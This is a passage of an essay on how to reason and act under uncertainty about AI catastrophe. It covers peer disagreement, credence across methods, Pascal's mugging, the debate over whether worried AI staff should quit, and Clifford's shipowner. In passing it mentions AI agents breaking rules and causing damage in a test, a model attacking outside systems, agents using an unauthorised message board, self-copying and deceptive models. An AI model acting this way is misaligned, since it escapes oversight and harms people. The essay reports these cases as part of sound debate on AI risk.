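Another defence of standing firm is that people have private evidence, such as an insight they can't put into words. An engineer who has spent years training AI systems may have a sense of how they behave that no report conveys. But the philosopher Richard Feldman replied that the other side may have private evidence too. In his example, two people look out at the same lawn, and one sees the dean of their college on it while the other sees nobody. Neither can share their experience with the other, yet both should become less confident. LeCun and Hinton each have decades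 of experience with neural networks, so neither can conclude from experience alone that the other is wrong.

Kelly's view is most useful when someone can identify an error. If a critic's confidence depends on reading a ten-year forecast as a forecast for 2030, you can point to the original and keep your view. Kelly's view is less useful when the dispute is over how much to trust a long argument, because both people will think they have read the evidence correctly and neither can check. Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, favours a moderate position and thinks moderate versions of the two views converge on it. For AI risk, a sensible moderate rule is to move some way towards the other person's view when you can't explain their mistake without assuming your own conclusion.

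### Are they equals, and are their opinions independent?

People who disagree are rarely exact equals. In the adversarial collaboration, most of the sceptics were superforecasters, while the worried participants included specialists in AI safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says people can still be peers if their different advantages balance out, but nobody has shown that they did here.

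That may not matter much. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but knowing this doesn't help you guess which is heavier if you have no other evidence. Similarly, Farid may doubt that sceptics and worried researchers are equally good judges, and still have no idea which group is better. He is probably not the equal of either group himself. If he can't tell which group to trust, he has much the same reason to suspend judgement as he would in a dispute between exact equals.

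People often decide who is a peer only after they hear the answer. Suppose you think Taylor knows as much about climate change as you do, and then she tells you that the planet isn't warming. You may reasonably conclude that she has made the mistake, because you were already very confident and had a great deal of evidence. A sceptic about AI risk has much weaker grounds for dismissing a colleague who puts the risk of extinction at 90%, since nobody has evidence about AI takeovers as strong as the evidence that the planet is warming. The sceptic should be able to name some failing other than the estimate itself, such as a record of bad forecasts. Worried people should be able to do the same before they dismiss a colleague who says 0.1%.

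Elga considers an objection to his own equal weight view: clever people disagree about nearly everything interesting in politics, philosophy and science, so giving weight to every peer might require us to suspend judgement about all of it. He denies that his view has this consequence. One possible reply is that people who disagree about AI risk usually also disagree about how quickly technology spreads, what training does to a system's goals and how far to trust theory. If you set aside your views on all of those, you may have no basis left for calling the other person an equal, although keeping them means relying on opinions that are also in dispute.

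The number of people who hold an opinion also counts for little unless they reached it independently. As with Goldman's hundred students, agreement is weaker evidence when people share sources. Disagreement, however, can mean more when people share training and evidence, because their opposite conclusions suggest that the evidence doesn't settle the question by itself. That is a better reason to suspend judgement than the number of people on each side.

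### Spreading credence across methods

Uncertainty about whom to trust often comes with uncertainty about how to estimate the risk at all. In his essay *X-Risk Agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that this second kind of uncertainty should stop us from treating the risk as negligible. He considers several methods. One starts from the fact that humanity has never wiped itself out. Another takes the apparent absence of alien civilisations as a possible sign that intelligent species tend to die out before they spread. A person could also defer to specialists on each danger, or judge the arguments directly. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

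1. We don't know which method is best.
2. We should therefore divide our credence among the reasonable ones.
3. Some of these give a disturbingly high risk.
4. Unless we can confidently rule those out, our overall estimate can't be negligible.

Suppose you give 70% weight to humanity's record of survival, which you think implies a risk of 0.01%. You give 25% to specialists who say 5%, and 5% to a comparison with species that met a cleverer competitor, which you think implies 40%. Your overall estimate is then about 3.3%, even though you mostly trust the reassuring method. For your estimate to be as low as one in a million, you would have to think a method giving 5% had at most a one in 50,000 chance of being right, even if every other method gave zero.

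Chappell thinks that someone who has looked into the subject no further than he has could reasonably put the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind this century at anywhere from about 0.1% to 5%. He leans towards 1%, and admits that the numbers are more or less made up. They include the risks from nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so they are not his p(doom) for AI.

A single objection does little to weaken this argument, because it usually defeats only one method. Chappell can imagine an objection that would lower his estimate from 1% to 0.1%, but not one that would persuade him there is nothing to worry about. The same reasoning counts against near-certainty of doom. Someone who gives 20% weight to a method that implies a 1% risk can't have an overall estimate above about 80%, however high the estimates from the other methods are.

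The difficult step is deciding which methods are reasonable. Only reasonable ones should count, since otherwise anyone could raise the total by inventing a method that gives a more pessimistic result. Someone who thinks the comparison with extinct species is useless may give it almost no weight, but they can't do the same with every method that gives a worrying result unless they have a good answer to each.

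Chappell's agnosticism is closer to Elif's position than to Farid's. Chappell doesn't think a catastrophe is likely. He suspends judgement on which method is right and on exactly how large the risk is, but he thinks he still has enough reason to reject complacency.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen draws a different conclusion from uncertainty in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, March 2023). He argues that nobody foresaw where the printing press or fossil fuels would lead when they were new, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including an AI catastrophe, as a "distant possibility". He also thinks that long arguments about the future make people gloomier, because it is easier to describe how a society could be destroyed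 than how all its parts will keep working together.

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander named what he saw as Cowen's mistake. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is too uncertain for anyone to predict. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. We would have no idea what was going to happen, but that would not be a reason to relax.

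Alexander considers three ways to rescue the argument. The first is that hardly anything has ever threatened to kill everyone, so we should assume the risk is low until somebody proves otherwise. But we have no track record for alien starships, or for machines cleverer than people. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1%. On this reasoning, we could make the starship safer by thinking of more things the aliens might want. The third is that we should treat anything unproven as impossible. Alexander compares this with early advice that there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

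Cowen called this a "gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links*. He complained that Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI development was happening anyway, and his arguments about competition with China and learning from history. He also invoked Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which people can't sensibly express as a probability. But Alexander, who put the chance of extinction at 33%, wanted Cowen to say whether "distant" meant 1%, 10% or 33%.

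Cowen can fairly complain that he never wrote that uncertainty alone makes AI safe. He supported work on alignment and had helped to fund some of it. His case for going ahead also relied on AI's benefits and on his belief that the old stability was ending whatever anyone did. Those are arguments about what to do, and a person could accept them while thinking the risk quite high. In May 2023 he was still asking for better arguments from the other side (Cowen, 2023, *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*).

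Alexander's objection does apply to the word "distant". If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can foresee that catastrophe is unlikely. Knightian uncertainty doesn't justify the word either, because someone who can't put a probability on an outcome can't call it improbable. Cowen also wrote that he expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, which is a forecast about a future he considers unforeseeable.

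Cowen is right that any one detailed scenario is unlikely. But if there were a hundred equally likely futures and people lost control in twenty of them, the risk would be 20%.

Alexander makes the opposite mistake when he says that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50%. His example is whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", both made-up words. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide the possibilities. If we divide them into "extinction" and "no extinction", each gets 50%. If we divide them into "extinction", "survival under AI control" and "survival under human control", extinction gets 33%. This is the same weakness he found in counting a hundred outcomes. Nobody who has read about AI risk is totally uncertain about it anyway, since they know far more about AI than about bloxors.

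Uncertainty should make confident people on both sides less confident. People who come to doubt their method of estimating AI risk should usually raise an estimate of 0.01% and lower one of 99%. A person needs some further reason to go from "I don't know" straight to "it will be fine" or "we are doomed".

### What a person can and cannot leave open

Farid can reasonably suspend judgement on whether catastrophe is likely if people build superintelligence with roughly current methods. Informed people put the chance both above and below 50%, and their disagreement depends on what goals training will produce and whether developers will get more than one chance, neither of which is settled. He has less reason to suspend judgement on whether a catastrophe is likely by 2100 whatever people do, because most of the surveyed researchers, superforecasters and even the worried participants in the adversarial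 collaboration put that chance below 50%. He may still suspend judgement if he thinks these groups share a mistake, but he should be able to say what it is.

It is harder to suspend judgement on whether a catastrophe is possible. In everyday use, "it could happen" often means that we don't know enough to rule it out. Someone who says "I can't tell whether AI will cause a catastrophe" has already accepted that one is possible in this sense. To deny that, they would have to know that at least one step necessary for a catastrophe won't happen, for example that nobody will ever build a system capable of taking control.

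"Possible" can also have a stronger meaning, which is that nature allows something to happen. Newport says that nobody knows whether superintelligence can be built, and a person could suspend judgement on that, as people once did about heavier-than-air flight. They would then be unsure whether nature allows a takeover by superintelligence, while still accepting that, for all they know, it does. They would also have to consider misuse, which doesn't depend on superintelligence.

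The claim that the risk is too high to ignore is stronger than the claim that a catastrophe is possible, but weaker than the claim that one is likely. Being undecided about whether a catastrophe is likely doesn't let Farid avoid the first claim, because a risk well below 50% can still be intolerable. If he thinks the chance might be 1% or 20%, he already believes it is far above the level people accept from a nuclear reactor. To call the risk negligible, he would need a reason to rule out both figures.

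## Acting and working without a settled view

In the summer of 2026, Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He saw little future for the kind of research he liked and was very worried that AI could kill everyone. In early September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers was not an expert and did not share Tsimerman's level of concern, but he agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. With so much at stake, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question, and he thought mathematical training prepared people well for it.

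His calculation about eight million lives is part of the same decision. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save 0.1% of about 8.2 billion people in expectation. Gowers doesn't need to know how large the risk is to use this calculation, as long as it is at least 0.1%. But the calculation assumes that the mathematicians achieve the reduction. If the institute has only a one in a thousand chance of doing so, the expected number of lives saved drops to about 8,200. The 0.1% also has to mean a tenth of a percentage point. Cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of itself, to 9.99%, would save about 820,000 lives. Tsimerman thinks a treaty to slow AI development would do far more in the short term than better mathematics, but he wants everyone to help.

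Gowers admits that he had been avoiding the subject of AI risk. Climate change was his "anxiety of choice", and part of him resisted thinking about AI because he feared the responsibilities that might follow. He asked himself whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. Somebody had once told him that nobody could read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* and not become a vegetarian, so he never read it and carried on eating meat. He put off Yudkowsky and Soares's book for similar reasons, until a colleague gave him a copy and he finished it within 24 hours.

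Gowers describes the debate as a series of layers. The bottom layer holds the arguments that occur to people when they first think about the subject, the next holds the usual replies, and so on. It disheartens him when climate change deniers repeat a bottom-layer argument that they could find answered with a quick search. Yet until recently his own arguments against AI risk were of this kind. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, in which he argued that an AI couldn't want to kill us unless it had wants in the first place. The recording never appeared, and Gowers thinks this is probably because he had so little to offer beyond the bottom layer.

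The objection that machines don't want things has led to several further arguments, from the reply that the chess program Stockfish steers towards a win without wanting anything to the dispute over whether AI agents' aims will outlast their tasks. Someone who has followed the argument that far and still can't decide is much better informed than someone who stopped at the original objection, though both may say "I don't know".

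### Choosing with a range of credences

Elif, from the earlier example, thinks the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. Suppose she has to vote on two proposals. A programme to monitor AI agents would remove a hundredth of the risk. A ten-year ban on more capable models would halve the risk but delay new medicines and economic growth. On a scale where a catastrophe does 100,000 units of harm, assume the monitoring does 1 and the ban does 5,000.

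| If the risk is | Harm prevented by monitoring (cost 1) | Harm prevented by the ban (cost 5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 500 |
| 10% | 100 | 5,000 |
| 30% | 300 | 15,000 |

Monitoring is worthwhile at every probability in Elif's range, and would be even at 0.2%, so she can vote for it without deciding what the risk is. The ban is worthwhile only above 10%, so her vote on it depends on whether she thinks the risk is that high, which she hasn't settled.

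She could find out more before voting. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. Voting for the ban now would gain 2,750 units on average (15.5% of 100,000, halved, minus 5,000). If she could learn the true figure first, she would support the ban only at 30%, where it gains 10,000, and her average gain would be 5,000. Learning the answer is therefore worth up to 2,250 units to her. It would be worth nothing to somebody already sure of either figure, because it wouldn't change their vote. So research on the risk can matter more to undecided people than to anyone else, which supports Gowers's reason for joining the panel.

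The answer has to come in time, however. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. If he is right that the answers will come too late, Elif can't wait for them. She has to vote based on something like her average credence, or support measures that keep a ban possible, such as ways to check whether anyone is breaking it.

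### Chappell's minimal argument

Some arguments for action ask for very little belief. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, offers one that he calls "ultra-minimal":

1. It is only a matter of time until people develop superintelligence, and there is at least a 1% chance that they will do it within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
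3. Even if progress is slower, people could gradually lose power to AI.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction.
5. AI risk therefore warrants urgent research and precautions.

Someone who has suspended judgement on whether a catastrophe is likely can accept every step of the argument. The conclusion does not specify which precautions to take, so Elif could accept it and still vote against the ban.

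A commenter called fergusq rejected the 1%, arguing that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so without special evidence the chance for any one of them is far below 1%. The commenter saw little or no such evidence, because language models lacked abilities that general intelligence needs, such as noticing what they cannot do and learning it efficiently. Early progress can also mislead. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against "exaggerated ideas" about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, and engineers did not build a general-purpose electronic computer until about a hundred years later.

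Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to come soon after a burst of surprising progress than at a random time. He thought no one could credibly deny that the present would rank among the 100 greatest breakthrough periods in computer science before superintelligence. If superintelligence is equally likely to follow any of those 100, the chance that it follows this one is 1%. Lovelace could have been 99% sure that progress would soon hit an obstacle and still have left a 1% chance that it wouldn't. Another commenter, David Mathers, started with a 25% chance over the next hundred years, or 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. He cut that to a fifth to be cautious and thought the remaining 0.5% was still worth worrying about.

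That exchange took place in January 2026, and events since then have made the 1% much easier to defend. The AI Futures Project's November forecast gives roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A reader who gives the forecasters only a one in twenty chance of being right still gets 2.5%. To stay below 1%, a reader now has to be very confident that the forecasters are wrong.

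The same commenter made two further objections, which don't depend on the 1%. The first was that companies, universities and governments already take AI risk seriously, so it isn't neglected. This affects whether one more person should join the effort, but it doesn't show that the effort was a mistake. The second was that nobody can do useful research on a technology that doesn't exist. This objection has also weakened, because researchers can now study agents that break rules to finish a task, as they did when they replayed AISI's July test in simulation. But nobody knows how much of what they learn will apply to a superintelligence.

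### Very small chances of very large losses

If a small chance of an enormous loss justifies action, the same argument might justify almost anything. Another commenter on Chappell's post pointed out that 1.2 billion people believe in Hinduism, including far more professors and scientists than believe in near-term superintelligence, and that its stakes are also very large. The commenter asked whether we should give it more than a 1% chance of being true and act accordingly. Mathers replied that supernatural claims conflict fairly directly with a scientific view of the world, while forecasts of powerful AI don't. Religions also give conflicting instructions, so a person who tried to insure against all of them would have no consistent way to act.

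Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging. In Speyer's version, from *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a mugger claims without evidence that something incredibly bad will happen unless you hand over five dollars. He is probably lying, but even a tiny probability multiplied by a large enough harm outweighs five dollars. If you refuse, he can threaten something worse.

Chappell is inclined to answer that we should give larger threats smaller probabilities. Suppose the mugger threatens a million deaths and you put the chance at one in a trillion, so the expected loss is a millionth of a death. If he then threatens a billion deaths, you lower the chance to one in a quadrillion. The expected loss stays the same, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. Chappell finds the enormous stakes of existential risk much more credible than the mugger's. Treating them differently has some support, since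 the case for AI risk rests on arguments and observations that people can examine, and the mugger offers none.

A 1% risk is also far larger than the mugger's. *X-Risk Agnosticism* puts the chance that any given nuclear reactor will fail catastrophically in its author's lifetime at less than one in a thousand, and still argues that reactors should have safety engineers. It sees a clear case for spending on global catastrophes unless they can be ruled out to something like one in a million. But it argues that the stakes don't justify spending 99.9% of the world's resources on preventing them, because someone unsure of every estimate shouldn't bet everything on one of them.

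The same worry applies to one person's donation. A gift might lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, which is worth about eight lives on Gowers's method but sounds a lot like the mugger's bargain. The difference is that a million such gifts would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Voting is similar, since millions of votes together always decide an election even though a single vote hardly ever does. The donor should worry more about whether the gift lowers the risk or raises it. If it has a one in a billion chance of preventing a catastrophe and nearly the same chance of causing one, for example by helping a company build dangerous systems sooner, the two almost cancel out and the gift is worth far fewer than eight lives.

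### Belief and working assumption

People who handle guns learn to treat every gun as loaded, including one they have just emptied. They don't believe the emptied gun is loaded, but they act as if it were because a needless precaution takes a few seconds, while wrongly assuming a gun is empty could kill someone.

People can choose to rely on a working assumption for a particular purpose without believing it is true. You can't decide to believe that an empty gun is loaded, but you can decide to handle it as if it were, and stop once you have locked it away.

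AI researchers can do the same. A tester can design her tests on the assumption that a model is trying to deceive her, even if she thinks it probably isn't. Järviniemi and colleagues advised testers to treat bad behaviour as important even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, and testers can follow that advice without deciding what the model really believed. A colleague studying whether the same model helps doctors write clearer letters can assume that it isn't deceiving anyone, though the two researchers may hold exactly the same beliefs.

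A working assumption can slowly become a belief, though. After five years of treating every model as hostile, a tester may forget that nobody has shown they are. She can check by asking whether she would bet at even odds that a given model is hostile. She also has to state the assumption when she reports her results. "If the model is hiding its abilities, it could break into this network" is a useful finding, but a reader who misses the "if" will come away believing something false.

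The choice of a working assumption also needs a justification, which depends partly on how much harm would result if the assumption were wrong and partly on who would be harmed. A company could assume that its safeguards will hold, because its engineers can't work otherwise. If the safeguards fail, people who never agreed to that assumption may be harmed.

### Five kinds of work

How much room a person has to stay undecided depends a great deal on their job.

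| Work | Does its value depend on the risk being real? | Can the worker stay neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Partly | Mostly |
| Testing models | Partly | About the results, but not about what counts as safe |
| Fairness research | No | Yes |
| Policy advice | It depends on the policy | About the probability, but not about what to do |
| Building more capable models | Yes, because a high risk could outweigh the benefits | No |

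Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. They might discover a system that is hiding its aims if the risk is real, and even if it isn't, they can help explain why a model recommended the wrong dose of a drug. A researcher in this field can go for years without a view on extinction, but she has to choose between looking for hidden aims and looking for medical errors. Her findings may also help developers make models more capable, so she can't assume that her work is harmless on every view of AI risk.

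Testing especially suits an undecided person because it produces the evidence they lack, and a tester with no position to defend may find it easier to report an unwelcome result. But someone has to decide what result counts as a pass. Suppose a model attacks an outside system in one of 200 tests. If customers run it a million times a day in similar conditions, that rate would produce 5,000 attacks daily. Anyone who calls that safe enough to release has taken a position on how much risk is tolerable. Testing can also cause damage, as the agents in AISI's July test showed, so testers need to contain a model properly whatever they expect it to do.

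Fairness researchers study, for example, whether a bank's model rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity. A model that does this harms people whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that the greatest risks of a technology have historically come from the people who control it. Many fairness researchers may agree, but their work doesn't require them to. A researcher could think extinction quite likely and still study lending, just as a heart surgeon doesn't have to think cancer is rare. The researcher gives up her neutrality only if she argues that her field should get money that would otherwise go to preventing extinction, because that claim depends on how large the risk is.

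A policy adviser has less freedom, because a minister who leaves the law alone has also made a decision. An adviser who says only that the experts disagree is in practice recommending that the minister do nothing. The adviser can instead say which measures are worth taking even at a 1% probability and which only above 10%, as in Elif's table, and remain neutral about the probability itself. The minister then has to decide whether to act as if the probability is above or below 10%.

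Someone who builds more capable models cannot stay neutral in practice. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth 1% of the harm of a catastrophe, and building it would raise the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of its present level. If the risk is now 1%, the model adds 0.1 percentage points, and the benefits are ten times the added expected harm. If the risk is 30%, the model adds 3 points, and the added expected harm is three times the benefits. The benefits and the added harm are equal at a risk of 10%, which is inside Elif's range. If she helps build the model, she acts as if the risk were below 10%, unless she has reason to think her involvement makes the model safer.

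Coxon did this kind of work. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese article by 不懂经 (2026), recounts his interview with *New York* magazine. At first the job felt much like other mathematical research, and he thought he could leave the philosophical and strategic questions to others. By the time he resigned, he was frightened of the company's next generation of models, or at the latest the one after that. A few hours before Coxon's announcement, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. "I'm honestly not sure," he added, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). OpenAI continued to train models while he was undecided.

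### Should worried staff quit?

People who share a belief about the risk can make opposite decisions about their jobs. Coxon left Anthropic, while senior colleagues who publicly endorsed his warning stayed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). *New York* interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. 不懂经 read the interviews as showing that they had known about the dangers before they joined, that some had joined because of them, and that what changed was their trust in the companies and the people who ran them.

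In autumn 2026 Alexander published *Against SURA*, which criticises a view he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". On this view, worried employees should quit even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its rivals, and worried companies and countries should stop even if others keep racing. Mowshowitz (2026) replied at length in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Despite their disagreement, both would prefer a global pause in AI development, which Alexander calls Plan A, and both accept that it probably won't happen.

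They disagree about what to do in the meantime. Alexander wants to protect a fallback, Plan C, in which the most safety-minded companies stay ahead of the others, use their lead to make a powerful system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. If everyone who worries about AI resigns, nobody will be left to carry out this plan. He thinks SURA makes sense only for people who hold some combination of four beliefs: that alignment would almost certainly fail under Plan C, that racing is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help bring about a pause.

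Mowshowitz thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" not to stop. He says that resigning and raising the alarm obviously works. He also thinks SURA might be a good idea even if all four beliefs were false. He grants that extreme versions could damage Plan C. He expects reasonable ones to help it, but he isn't sure.

An invented example shows how small a difference can decide the disagreement. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a pause, and humanity's chance of surviving is 90% with a pause and 50% without one, under Plan C. The overall chance of survival is then 54% (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5), most of which comes from Plan C. Now suppose resignations raise the chance of a pause to 15%. If they also reduce the chance of surviving under Plan C to 45%, the overall chance falls to about 52%, and Alexander is right. If they reduce it only to 49%, the overall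 chance rises to about 55%, and Mowshowitz is right. Nobody can measure the chance of surviving under Plan C precisely enough to detect that four-point difference.

Some of the argument may also be about a position that few people hold. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which one company stops training more capable models, moves its staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. That would avoid much of the harm to Plan C. Irving adds that it may be easier to persuade a company to pause than to get it to promise to pause if others agree, because the promise would require it to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies.

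Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has only "medium confidence" in his own criticism of Alexander, and thinks anybody more confident than that about where AI is going is "totally crazy". He still takes a side in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), because his objection rests mainly on the moral rule that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. He argues that Plan C fails this test because it amounts to saying that we are the good guys and so we must get there first, and others can say the same. A person can apply this rule without estimating the risk, but they still have to ask what happens if, as Alexander fears, only the most careful people follow it.

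An undecided employee can draw on arguments for both leaving and staying. Their departure would slow the company more if they were hard to replace quickly, and its effect on safety would depend on their job. Someone who makes models more capable has a weak reason to stay if their main reason is that a successor would do the same work, because that implies the company would lose very little if they left. The argument for staying is much stronger for someone who runs the only team that tests for dangerous behaviour, provided that managers act on what the team finds.

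### Clifford's shipowner

In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship was old, and people had suggested that it might not be safe. He thought of paying for an overhaul, but then reminded himself that it had come home from many voyages, and he put his trust in Providence. Eventually he sincerely believed that the ship was safe. It sank in mid-ocean, and he collected the insurance.

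Clifford held the owner responsible for the deaths because the owner had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. He had reached it by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford added that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he would still have had no right to his belief.

Suspending judgement can be the right attitude to whether a ship is sound, but it doesn't give the owner permission to send other people out on it. Suppose he says, "I've heard both sides and I can't tell whether she is seaworthy," and then lets her sail. He hasn't believed anything on poor evidence, but the passengers still drown. If anything, his position is worse than that of Clifford's owner, who had at least persuaded himself that they would live.

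The shipowner's doubt is honest if it affects what he does. An owner who really can't tell whether the ship is safe will order an inspection, delay the voyage or warn the passengers. One who avoids the question will always decide that his uncertainty lets him make the profitable choice. He may also accept one captain's word that the ship is fine but demand a full survey before believing it isn't. Some worried people do the reverse and treat every reassuring result as a trick. That is equally one-sided, though a false alarm usually puts fewer lives at risk than false reassurance.

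Gowers's avoidance was a mild case, because he wasn't putting others at risk and he eventually read the book. Coxon's early attitude was closer to the shipowner's. He left the strategic questions to others while helping to build the models that raised them, although he later faced them and gave up his job.

AI differs from the ship in ways that support each side. A shipwright can put an old vessel in dry dock and find the rot, but nobody can yet inspect a model's goals that way, so more doubt will remain after an honest effort to remove it. Delay can also do harm. The emigrants may be escaping a famine, and some patients will die if a new medicine arrives five years late. Avoiding that harm can justify sailing with a known risk, but the passengers should still be told about it.

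### What an undecided person still owes

Some duties, such as disclosure, don't depend on reaching a view. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) describes a letter published in June 2024, in which current and former employees of both companies warned about the dangers of advanced AI. An engineer who sees agents using an unauthorised message board may have no idea what it implies about extinction, but she can still tell that other people would need to know about it to form their own views. If she waits until she has decided what it means, she keeps evidence from people who might understand it better.

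The duty covers interests as well as incidents. When Tao published Green's post, he stated his support for the mathematicians' letter and his work with the AI industry in the same sentence, so readers could take both into account. Undecided people should disclose their interests too, because saying "I don't know" may help them keep a job, a grant or a friendship that a clear answer would put at risk.

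Another duty is to be willing to look into the question. Gowers admits that, out of laziness, he had not read up on the Hugging Face break-in and had missed some of the more worrying details. Not everyone needs to spend 80 hours on the subject, as the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration did. A shopkeeper who uses a chatbot to write advertisements needs to spend very little time on it, while the head of a team that trains leading models should spend a great deal. Gowers's layers give a rough measure of whether someone has done enough, which is whether they can give the best reply to their favourite argument and say what they think of that reply.

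People with influence over AI should also avoid making it harder for others to find out how dangerous it is. A company that says nobody knows how dangerous its models are can't honestly cite that uncertainty as a reason to refuse outside testers. A person's doubts may also shift to suit their circumstances. An engineer who intends to keep working while undecided can guard against this by writing down what would make her stop, such as an agent copying itself outside the company's control, and giving the note to a colleague who will hold her to it.
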